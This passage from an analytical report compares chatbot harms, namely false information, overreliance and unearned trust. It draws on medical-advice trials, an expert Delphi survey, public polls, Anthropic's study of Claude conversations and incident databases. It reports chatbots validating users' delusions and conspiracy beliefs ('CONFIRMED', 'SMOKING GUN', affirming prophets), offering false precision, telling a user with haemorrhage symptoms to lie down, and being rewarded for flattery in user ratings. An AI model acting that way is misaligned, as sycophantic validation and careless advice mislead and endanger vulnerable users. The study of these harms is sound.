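Neither figure estimates how often people accept a factual error. The chatbot argued against opinions that participants already held about basic income, but a parent who doesn't know the dose has no opinion to defend. The experiment also provides little evidence about unearned trust. People who had trusted the chatbot beforehand changed their opinions somewhat more (0.060 standard deviations versus 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

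### The cost of too much doubt

Sceptics also worry that warnings can themselves do harm. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that exaggerated alarm can make people distrust accurate news. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* provides some evidence of a related problem. In two experiments with 1,223 people, a misleading AI-written article influenced participants' reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. Warning them about AI sources beforehand lowered their trust in AI-generated information generally but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, whereas correcting the article's content afterwards did.

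A general warning may therefore make people doubt correct answers without protecting them from wrong ones. How much this matters depends on how often chatbots are right. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time, and people accept its correct and wrong answers at the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment (92.7% and 79.8%). Out of 1,000 answers, they would accept about 40 wrong ones and reject about 69 correct ones. At those acceptance rates, underreliance (rejecting correct answers) becomes more common than overreliance (accepting wrong ones) once the chatbot is right more than about 92% of the time.

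That doesn't make rejecting correct answers more harmful than accepting wrong ones. Someone who rejects a correct answer may already know it or find it elsewhere, and so lose only a few minutes. People who accept a wrong answer have usually stopped looking. People might also accept more correct answers as they learn how reliable the chatbot is.

Underreliance is common even among professionals, such as the dermatologists who seldom corrected a wrong diagnosis after getting good advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Yazan and colleagues found that some ordinary users checked every answer because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot.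 Checking takes time but is otherwise harmless, unless the person ends up preferring a worse source.

### Chatbots and medical advice

Bean and colleagues tested how much of a chatbot's medical knowledge reaches the people who consult it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on which of five options, from self-care to calling an ambulance, was best for each. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that might explain each one.

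The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Some had to consult one of three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would, usually a web search or their own knowledge. Each participant handled one or two scenarios, giving 600 responses for each model and for the control group.

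When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

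Much of the information never reached the models. They mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with more than 90% of the time when they had the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. In seven of those, the person mentioned further symptoms later. A doctor would normally ask about the missing symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter.

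About half or more of the models' useful suggestions also appear to have gone unused, since the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations but people named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The models typically offered two or three possible conditions, and 34% of these were on the doctors' lists, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in people's final answers. People were therefore only slightly better at picking out the relevant suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

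The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. A model correctly told one to seek emergency care, but the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the participants were in the UK.

The advice to lie down was dangerous misinformation. But misinformation doesn't explain most of the gap between the models' results and their users'. A model can list three possible illnesses without saying anything false, even if only one of them fits. The models could also solve most of the cases when given the facts, so an ordinary test of medical knowledge would not have revealed the problem. Bean and colleagues tried such a test, with questions like those in medical licensing exams, and found that the scores barely predicted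 how well people did with the models.

Overreliance doesn't fit well either, because people often failed to use the correct suggestions they received. Underreliance describes that failure better, but it can't fully explain the results. If people had only ignored good advice, they should have named relevant conditions about as often as the control group, but they did worse. The chatbot probably replaced a web search that would have helped them more. Bean and colleagues advise people to use online searches or their own judgement instead, so they evidently don't think the trial shows the public distrusting a good adviser.

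The result partly supports the sceptics. On the decision that matters most, whether and where to seek help, people did about as well with the chatbots as with their usual methods. Mainly, they missed a possible benefit, since GPT-4o on its own chose the right action 64.7% of the time. However, the trial took place in late 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models would probably do better with the full scenario, but Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether their users would benefit. The participants were also not ill, and a frightened person with a real headache might describe it more fully or might be worse at weighing up the answer.

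### Debunking conspiracy theories

Sceptics can also point to false beliefs that chatbots have weakened. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This surprised many researchers, because an influential view held that such beliefs meet psychological needs and so resist evidence. A fall of 20% would take someone from 80% confidence to 64%, so a person can become more doubtful and still lean towards believing the theory.

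*Science*, which published the research, has since attached an editorial expression of concern to it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the team applied its participant screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error added extra rows to the public dataset. The team reported that a corrected analysis gave results of about the same size, but *Science* was still evaluating those results when it issued the notice.

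Other evidence besides that dataset supports the finding. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended it to theories with a long history and close ties to religious identity, though all three original researchers took part. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

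It is less clear how often this happens outside experiments. The researchers told the model to change people's minds and recruited people to listen. At home, it can happen only if a believer brings up the theory and the chatbot disagrees, which a sycophantic one may not do. Some people may also soften a belief simply because someone has asked them to think about it. The later experiments by Costello and colleagues also showed that a model can strengthen such beliefs about as much as it can weaken them, depending on its instructions.

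This makes it hard to use the debunking results and the eight-week experiment together. If chatbots rarely change minds in everyday use because the right conversation seldom takes place, they rarely debunk conspiracy theories either. If people have these conversations often enough for chatbots to correct many false beliefs, chatbots can also create many. Sceptics could resolve this by showing that ordinary chatbots argue for the truth much more often than against it. That is plausible for well-known conspiracy theories, but the debunking trials don't test it.

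Research has found that chatbots increase political knowledge as effectively as a web search. This is probably better evidence of an everyday benefit, because it concerns people looking for information. But someone who would otherwise have searched the web gains convenience and little extra knowledge.

### What averages can hide

An average effect close to zero can hide large shifts in a few people. If 3% of people shifted by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved, the average effect would be 0.03 standard deviations, about the same as that of eight weeks of covert argument. The researchers did not report such a pattern, and it may not have existed, but the average alone can't rule it out. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that misinformation does little to the average person because a small minority consumes most of it, which leaves open what it does to that minority.

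Experiments are also too small to detect rare harms. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000, perhaps by encouraging a delusion. An experiment with 3,160 people would have about a 3% chance of including even one such case, while a service with 100 million users would have 1,000 such cases. Researchers can't deliberately expose people to the most dangerous errors, so a trial of medical advice uses invented symptoms, and no participant takes a wrong dose.

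The same reasoning applies to underreliance. A parent who ignores a chatbot's correct advice to go to hospital may lose a child, and that loss would be just as invisible in an average. Severe harm to a few people is therefore a reason to take rare mistakes of both kinds seriously, and to count any increase in one kind when trying to reduce the other.

Adding up benefits and injuries also ignores who receives them. If a chatbot helps a thousand parents give the right dose and leads one to poison a child, the total may favour the chatbot, but that child is still harmed. Sceptics can reply that people accept injuries from medicines and cars in return for their benefits, but people accept them more readily when nobody could have prevented the injury without giving up the benefit. A chatbot that displayed the official leaflet beside its answer could still have helped the thousand parents, and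 might have stopped the one who gave the wrong dose.

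## How experts and the public rank the harms

Most of the experiments above test one harm at a time, so they don't show how the three compare. Saeri and colleagues tried to put AI risks on a common scale. Between September and November 2025, they asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm each of the 24 risks in the MIT repository was likely to do by 2030.

In the experts' severity ratings, false information came fifth and overreliance 20th. But when they chose the risks that concerned them most, overreliance came eighth and false information was not in the top five. Surveys suggest that the public worries roughly as much as experts do about inaccurate answers, and more than experts do about people losing contact with each other.

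### How the experts gave their ratings

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This lets people correct misunderstandings, and nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in public. The study had three rounds, and 214 people completed them all.

Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Nearly half worked at universities, and nine worked at frontier AI companies.

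For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The researchers defined the levels for ten areas of harm, including these three:

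| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Toxic or malicious content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most moderately offensive content |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Hate speech, or harmful misinformation affecting thousands |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Targeted harassment or incitement to violence |
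| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Coordinated attacks or mass radicalisation |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Breakdown of society, or of truth and trust worldwide |

If a risk could do several kinds of harm, the experts had to rate it at the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the data. A risk that killed nobody could therefore count as catastrophic because of its cost.

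A risk's severity score is the average severity level, weighted by the points given to each level. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk with 20 points on negligible, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic scores 2.55.

### What fifth place means for false information

These are the five risks with the highest scores under business as usual. The last column is calculated from the two before it. If the average level is *m* and the chance of catastrophe is *c*, the average level without a catastrophe is (*m* − 5*c*)/(1 − *c*).

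| Risk | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Average level without a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 3.08 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 3.19 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 3.09 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 3.13 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 3.21 |

Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, so the order of these five means little. False information has the lowest chance of catastrophe but the highest average level of harm when no catastrophe occurs. The experts apparently expected it to cause serious harm fairly reliably, which is consistent with a problem made up of many ordinary errors.

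A score slightly above 3 is also less alarming than it sounds. The scale measures total harm over five years, and 99 casualties or a loss of $100 million would still count as level 3. A technology used worldwide could reach that level while helping far more people than it hurt.

The bigger difficulty is that the experts may have been thinking largely of deliberate deception. The definition they saw covers AI systems that "inadvertently generate or spread" incorrect or deceptive information, which would include a chatbot giving the wrong dose of paracetamol. But four of the five comments on this risk in the study's supplement mention scams, disinformation or propaganda. One expert put the cost of scams in Australia at around $10 billion a year and argued that the global figure was far above the catastrophic level. Another wrote that false information was keeping fascist governments in power.

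The study has separate categories for fraud and disinformation campaigns. Saeri and colleagues selected the comments partly because they reflected views that several experts shared, so other raters may also have associated false information with deliberate deception. If many did, that association accounts for part of false information's high score, and a chatbot's unintentional errors would score lower on their own.

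The fifth commenter was more sceptical, arguing that people already get a lot of misinformation from sources such as television news, and that this limits how much AI can add.

Vasco Grilo, commenting on *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post by Slattery (2026), one of the study's researchers, asked how much the study's probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk and not only AI. If they would hardly change, the experts may have been rating old dangers that have become associated with AI. For example, an expert who counted all scams, or all misinformation about COVID, would not have estimated how much chatbots add.

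The experts thought that false information could be reduced. With pragmatic mitigations, their estimate of the chance that it would cause a catastrophe fell to 7%, according to the trade publication PPC Land. But one expert doubted that any amount of money could keep the damage below $100 billion over five years.

### Why overreliance ranks 20th on one list and eighth on the other

After rating severity, the experts named up to three risks that concerned them most. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (a shared picture of the facts; 21.6%), and dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

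The experts showed little agreement. If they had picked three risks at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, and even the most popular got only about twice that. Only one or two people separated third place from fourth. A fair number of experts worry about overreliance, which came eighth, but its rank doesn't show that they think it is worse than the risks just below it.

Part of the difference between the two lists may come from who answered. Experts rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, but everyone could choose from all 24 risks when naming concerns. Seventy-one people claimed expertise on false information and 111 on overreliance, so the two severity scores come from different, though probably overlapping, groups. People who study false information may be more pessimistic in general than people who study overreliance.

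Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own fields may seem more vivid to them. The figures give little support to another possibility, that people choose risks in their own field, which would favour risks with many specialists. The largest group, 163 people, claimed expertise on AI's lack of transparency, which isn't among the top five concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 84 people claimed expertise on them.

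The severity scale probably explains more. Two of its ten areas, toxic content and democratic norms, mention misinformation explicitly. The catastrophic level for toxic content includes a worldwide breakdown of truth and trust, and the area for democratic norms lists widespread misinformation campaigns. No area covers lost skills, loneliness or dependence on a machine. An expert who thought overreliance would leave millions of people less able to think for themselves had to express this harm as deaths, financial losses or violated rights.

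The five-year limit adds to the problem. One expert who named overreliance as a top concern described "a gradual erosion of human agency and critical judgment" that "evolves silently" and is very hard to reverse once institutions depend on it. This erosion could be well under way by 2030 without causing a measurable disaster. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are easier to picture for security risks than for gradual social change.

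Some harm from overreliance does fit the scale. One expert, who found it hard to imagine only negligible or minor harm, pointed to lawyers who had filed invented citations and estimated that a single case could easily cost $10,000. At $10,000 each, the more than 2,300 filings in Charlotin's database would have cost about $23 million, enough to reach level 3 without counting any other kind of overreliance. But that total is tiny compared with the losses from cybercrime, so a scale that ranks risks by total damage will put this harm near the bottom.

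People can also worry about a harm for reasons other than the damage they expect. One expert chose loss of human agency, a related category, partly because they expected others to neglect it while there was still time to prevent the worst outcomes. That is a good reason to worry about a risk now, even if most of the harm would come after 2030.

### Where trust appears in the experts' reasons

The study doesn't rank unearned trust because it has no category for it, but the idea appears in the experts' comments. One expert raised their ratings of people's vulnerability to overreliance after deciding that the panel had underestimated the problem. This expert argued that because generative AI is "nearly accurate", people gradually lose their suspicion, come to trust it for everything and are then caught out by a large error.

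This is much the same argument that Weidinger and colleagues made about a model that is right 99% of the time. In this argument, trust leads to overreliance, but in the study it could only count towards overreliance. Another expert blamed unsafe use by people who don't understand the systems' limitations, which could equally describe misplaced trust.

Experts' reasons sometimes counted toward a different category from the one they described. One expert gave loss of human agency a 10% chance of severe harm, citing people who use AI daily as a therapist or companion and reports linking this use to suicide. The expert called this overreliance, but it raised the score for loss of human agency.

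The ranking of concerns also depends on how the categories are divided. Harms from bad information are split among three categories: false information, loss of consensus reality, and disinformation and influence. If the last two had been a single category, between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts would have chosen it, depending on how many chose both, and it might have ranked first. Combining overreliance with loss of agency would also have moved overreliance up the list.

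The experts agreed more about who should deal with the risks. For nearly all 24 risks, they rated users and the public as the most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. The documents in the MIT repository, by contrast, more often attribute overreliance to people. One expert put much of the blame on companies that build products with other firms' models, since they may have reasons not to use methods that reduce overreliance. A company that earns more when people use its chatbot more often has little incentive to make them check its answers.

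### What the probabilities are worth

The experts judged that each of the 24 risks, including overreliance, had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with pragmatic mitigations. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage. A 5% chance of harm on that scale is an extraordinary claim to make about overreliance, which ranked near the bottom of the list.

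There are good reasons to doubt the figures. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. People worried about AI are also more likely to answer a survey about its dangers. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through other participants, 163 completed the survey. Others nominated themselves. Each person rated the subjects they had chosen to work on, and may have been especially worried about those.

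Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. They defined catastrophe as 800 million deaths instead of 1 million, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Saeri and colleagues found their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a wide range, since a figure ten times smaller than 12.8% would be about 1.3%.

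The confidence interval for false information, 8.9% to 18.1%, shows roughly how much the average might have varied with a different selection of similar experts. It doesn't resolve the doubts above, because if the experts all tended to exaggerate, the whole interval would be too high.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures as if the risks were independent, because they are probably related. A single disaster might count under several headings, for example a cyberattack that exploited dangerous capabilities that a company had released too early under competitive pressure. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If these were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

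"We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen," Slattery told MIT Sloan's magazine in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. He added that experts thought the risks were worth paying attention to now.

The ranking could still be right if everyone exaggerated by the same amount, but that is doubtful in this study because different people rated different risks. The ratings are also a year old and reflect expectations from before the models of 2026. The gap of 15 places between false information and overreliance is probably too large to be chance, but it shows which risk better fits a scale of large, countable damage. It is weak evidence about which one harms more chatbot users.

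The study also doesn't show which risk is most worth acting on, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

### What the public worries about

In 2024, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It asked both groups how concerned they were about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Among the public, 66% were extremely or very concerned, as were 70% of the experts.

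The public and the experts differed more about relationships than about inaccurate information. In Pew's survey, 57% of the public were extremely or very concerned about AI leading to less connection between people, compared with 37% of the experts. Both groups worried more about inaccurate information, by 9 percentage points among the public and 33 among the experts. The experts' order resembles the severity ranking in the Delphi study, though Pew's question about connection covers only part of what people mean by overreliance.

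The public also expects AI to weaken some human abilities. Pew surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) and found that 53% thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% thought it would make them better. Half expected it to harm people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and 5% expected it to help. These are predictions about society, and few respondents can have had much evidence for them. But they suggest that the gradual loss of ability, which the Delphi scale handles badly, is among people's worries about AI.

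Surveys can't measure unearned trust directly, but researchers can ask people separately whether they trust AI and whether they check its output. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of these, 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Yet among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

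The first two figures describe different groups, so they need not conflict. People who distrust AI may avoid using it, and those who use it at work probably trust it more than average. The 66% also includes people who skipped the check once with an unimportant email, so it doesn't measure overreliance.

The 56% figure is more worrying because it concerns actual mistakes. It may be too low, since people can report only the mistakes they discovered, and those who never check will discover fewer. But the survey didn't compare these mistakes with those the same employees would have made without AI.

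Many people worry about inaccurate information, but few ChatGPT users say they open its sources. Pew asked about "people" getting inaccurate information, so respondents may have been thinking of others. Someone can be very concerned that chatbots mislead the public and still feel quite sure of the answers they get themselves.

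## What records of real use and real incidents show

Researchers can analyse real conversations, news reports and lawsuits to find out what happens when people use chatbots, whereas expert ratings and public surveys record what people expect or fear. In the largest study of conversations, a chatbot distorted people's beliefs mainly by agreeing with them, and seldom by inventing facts. News reports of AI misinformation fell in 2025, while reports of people harmed through their interactions with AI rose. But all these records are incomplete, and some harms are much less likely than others to appear in any of them.

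### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so they could study ordinary use that outsiders rarely see.

They looked for conversations that could leave people with less control over their own lives, in any of three ways. A chatbot can distort someone's beliefs about reality, for example by agreeing that the government is plotting against them. It can replace the person's values with its own when they ask who is right in a quarrel. It can also take over actions that ought to express the person's values, such as writing the message that ends a relationship. The first involves misinformation, broadly defined, and the other two are closer to overreliance.

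The analysis was automated. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little bearing on these questions, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the AI, dependence on it, and treatment of it as an authority. Finally, it summarised the conversations, and the researchers used their software to group similar summaries so they could study patterns without reading people's chats.

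In an example from Anthropic's summary of the study, a user with common symptoms fears a rare disease. If Claude replies that many conditions share those symptoms and recommends seeing a doctor, the rating for reality distortion is "none". If it confirms the user's diagnosis without caveats, the rating is "severe".

Even a severe rating means only that the conversation had the *potential* to do harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to the power of a doctor, who explains the illness and controls the prescriptions and so could badly mislead a patient, though most doctors don't. They counted harm as *actualized* only when the same conversation contained signs of it, such as a user who had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted.

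### How common the patterns were

These are the rates from Anthropic's summary. The moderate ones are approximate.

| Pattern | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs about reality | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
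| Dependence | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Which problem looks biggest depends on whether moderate cases are counted along with severe ones. Among severe cases alone, distorted beliefs are the most common, at 0.076% of conversations. When moderate cases are included, distorted actions are the most common, with 13,172 conversations compared with 7,200 for distorted beliefs. Someone who thinks misinformation is the main harm could cite the severe cases, and someone who thinks it is overreliance could cite the combined counts.

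Signs of actual harm were rarer. The software found actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, and actualized action distortion in 0.018%, or about 270. It also checked for actual harm in conversations it had rated moderate, so the 720 are not all from severe cases. It found no actualized distortion of value judgements, but this would be hard to detect because people whose values have shifted may not notice.

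In the first group, users told Claude things like "you've opened my eyes" as they adopted conspiracy theories or came to believe that someone was secretly in love with them. Some cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most showed no regret. In the second group, users had sent messages drafted or coached by Claude to partners, former partners or relatives, and often regretted it at once. One typical comment was "it wasn't me". Harm varied widely in both groups, since a person who only says that a false theory makes sense is harmed much less than one who leaves a partner because of it.

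Severe dependence meant that users seemed unable to get through the day without Claude. Some asked it whether to shower or eat first. Others worried about reaching their message limit, or dismissed therapy and family as unhelpful. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence suggested that the user had no working support from other people, but most users had some.

The figure for treating the AI as an authority is less reliable. Many of these users called Claude a mentor or expert, and some called it "Master". But the software also flagged conversations in which users made Claude call *them* "Master", and some of the other flagged conversations were role play. Severe cases outnumber moderate ones only for this pattern, which suggests the software had trouble classifying it.

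None of these categories measures unearned trust. A user who calls Claude a mentor may be asking about a subject on which it is reliable, and a parent who trusts its wrong answer about a paracetamol dose has no reason to mention that trust. The study does offer indirect evidence. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or were attached to it. This fits the view that bad answers do harm when people trust them too much. However, the same software inferred both the user's attitude and the harm from the same text, and a user with delusions might show both for other reasons.

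Sharma and colleagues apply Claude's rates to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. About 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. The researchers consider 100 million conservative because ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. But the calculation assumes that Claude's rates apply to other chatbots. About 40% of Claude conversations involve software development, where these problems are rare, so a chatbot that people use more for personal matters could have higher rates. The figures also count conversations rather than people, and the same troubled person may have many conversations.

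The labels are another source of uncertainty. One person checked the severity ratings on 50 conversations, each rated on all seven patterns. The software agreed exactly with that person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. One-level errors matter a good deal here because the software rated about five times as many cases of reality distortion moderate as severe. If it rated one in ten truly moderate conversations as severe, more than half of its severe cases would be mislabelled. The first screening step probably lowered the totals, though, since in a test it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full analysis would have rated moderate or severe on some pattern.

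The researchers checked the actual-harm labels on only a handful of examples. They argue that their rates are probably lower bounds, because users who regret something seldom return to tell the chatbot. This is plausible, but the events are so rare that one or two false alarms in every 10,000 conversations could make up much of the total, so the rates are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

### Agreement and false precision

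The most important finding for comparing the three harms is that Claude distorted users' beliefs most often by validating what they already thought, and rarely by inventing facts outright. The next most common way was false precision, meaning confident detail about something nobody could know, such as the percentage chance that a former partner will reply. Claude also diagnosed people it had never spoken to (one typical claim was that a husband was "clearly a narcissist") and interpreted tarot cards.

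In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were watching them. They offered ordinary events, such as a technical glitch or a coincidence of timing, as evidence, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users then built on each reply, often over 30 to 50 exchanges. In another group, Claude affirmed that users were prophets or divine beings. Conversations that distorted beliefs usually escalated in this way, while those about values or actions mostly stayed at the same level, with users returning with one decision after another.

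The beliefs most often involved were about what other people think and feel. A parent can check a medicine dose against the leaflet, but someone who asks whether an ex still loves them has no similar source to check. Improving the model's factual recall would not help much either, because the model has no information about how the ex feels and can only answer accurately by saying so.

This finding weakens the case that false answers are the main harm, unless misinformation also covers confirming a false belief or claiming a 70% chance of something unknowable. It is also hard to classify as overreliance, since these users wanted support for a belief they already held and were not handing over a task. Unearned trust may explain why the support convinced them, but people also welcome agreement from sources they don't especially trust.

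Anthropic stresses that users played a part and were not "passively manipulated". They did ask "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", and rarely objected to the reply. But the company has an interest in this reading, and many of the users were in no state to seek a balanced view. Anthropic itself concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but would not be enough.

A more basic reason for caution is that the method was much better at finding validation than ordinary factual errors. If a chatbot agrees with a user who claims to be a time-traveller, the problem is visible in the transcript, but if it gives a slightly wrong tax deadline, the transcript shows only a plausible answer and a satisfied user. The rating model was instructed to rely on its judgement of expert consensus rather than research each claim exhaustively, and it may make some of the same factual errors as the model it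 was rating. The first screening step may also have removed many brief factual questions.

The estimates of how often each mechanism appeared are coarse as well. The researchers' software derived them from summaries of 132 groups of conversations, and a summary could leave out a falsehood found in only a few of a group's conversations. The study does show that agreement was the usual cause among the conversations it could recognise as distorting. It doesn't show that chatbots validate false beliefs more often than they make factual mistakes, and the error rates from other research make that unlikely.

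### Personal topics and satisfied users

The risk was highest in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, although a chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure closer to 9.5%. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. The same chart shows signs of actual harm in about 0.34% of health conversations. An average over all of Claude's traffic therefore understates the risk for someone who mainly asks about their marriage or symptoms.

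Sharma and colleagues applied the same analysis to more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This agrees with the experiments in which people trusted a flattering chatbot more than a critical one.

Users who appeared to regret an action gave below-average ratings, but those who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ones. That makes sense, because people who hold a false belief don't know it is false. A company therefore can't rely on customer complaints to discover this kind of harm.

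Ratings also matter because companies use human preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to predict which answer people would prefer. They gave it up to 32 possible replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over the user's judgement. Choosing the replies it scored highest made little difference to how often this behaviour occurred. So the training signal didn't discourage the behaviour in Claude, though it also didn't encourage it as strongly as raw ratings might have.

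In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. The rise also occurred within personal subjects, so more frequent discussion of those subjects can't fully explain it. Anthropic reports that sycophancy was declining from one generation of its models to the next, which makes the rise harder to explain. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as models made fewer plain mistakes, users may have had fewer of them to rate thumbs down, so personal conversations made up more of the sample. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and the data don't cover any model released in 2026.

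### What the incident databases contain

Incident databases start from reported harms. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, gathers news coverage of AI-related harm and merges the reports of each event into a single incident. Its sister project, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to sort 1,600 of these incidents into the categories of the MIT repository and to rate how severe they were, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

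Booth (2026), in the *Time* article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, found that reports of AI-generated misinformation in the tracker fell in 2025, while reports of human-computer interaction incidents rose. That domain includes overreliance and delusions linked to ChatGPT. Taken at face value, these trends suggest that overreliance is replacing misinformation as the larger problem.

There are at least two other explanations. The tracker assigns each incident to one category, so when a chatbot confirms a delusion, the incident counts under human-computer interaction even though the chatbot's answer was false. If chatbots invented fewer facts but confirmed more false beliefs, misinformation would therefore appear to fall. News interest also changes. Silly chatbot mistakes made headlines in 2023 but are now too ordinary to report, while deaths linked to chatbots still get coverage.

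Both trends are small beside the growth of deliberate abuse. Booth found that reports of people using AI maliciously have risen eightfold since 2022. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those in 2025, and most of these were fraud or scams. Losing money to a fake video of a celebrity is a different harm from being misled by a chatbot's error. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also reports that the share of incidents caused by AI systems' lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. The number of such incidents may still have risen, because the total grew so quickly.

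Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, groups its new entries by theme every three months. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers February to April, and a later roundup covers May to July. The groups most relevant to this report are small.

| Group | Added February to April 2026 | Added May to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
| Political misinformation and influence | 16 | 25 |
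| Errors in legal, policy, news and other formal records | 10 | 19 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence, delusion or dependence | 9 | 11 |
| All new incidents | 109 | 148 |

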